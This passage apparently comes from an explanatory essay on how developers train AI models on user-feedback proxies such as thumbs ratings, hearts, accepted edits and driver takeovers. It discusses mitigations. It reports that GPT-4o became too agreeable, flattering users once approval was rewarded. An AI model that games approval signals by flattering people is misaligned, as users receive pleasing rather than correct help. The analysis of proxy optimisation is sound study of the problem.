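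Expert testers can notice faults that no test covers, as some did with GPT-4o. But their judgement is hard to defend when the test results look good, and a few testers can try only a tiny share of the conversations that millions of users will have.

Developers can also wait for later outcomes. An edit that is still in the code after a month is better evidence than one accepted a minute ago. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But late signals are scarce and hard to connect with a particular answer. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict. Such signals also arrive too late for Cursor's five-hour cycle.

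A later signal isn't necessarily better, either. People may return to a chatbot every day because it helps them or because they have become dependent on it. If The Decoder's account is right, OpenAI was already tracking return rates while GPT-4o was becoming too agreeable. Developers have to measure an outcome closer to what they want, such as whether the user's code works or a medical answer was correct, and they or someone else may have to pay for that check.

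Limiting how strongly training optimises for a proxy also helps. Meta did this by lowering the weight on hearts and penalising versions that moved too far from the original model. Han and colleagues suggest going further and rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. In the example with three kinds of answer, the developer would have done best to stop after about four rounds, but it would have needed to measure accuracy separately to know that.

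The most cautious option is for engineers to use feedback to diagnose problems, without using it as a reward in training. The model is then not trained directly to win approval. This suits driver takeovers well, because drivers often take over when the system has made no mistake. However, this approach is slower and more expensive, and reviewers have biases of their own. They will also miss failures that users didn't notice, unless the developer adds a random sample of ordinary use.

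Some pressure towards approval remains even then. If a company builds ten candidate versions and releases the one with the best ratings or the fewest takeovers, it is still selecting for the proxy, though far more weakly than training that makes thousands of small adjustments. User ratings shaped the GPT-4o update both through the thumbs reward and through the decision to release it.
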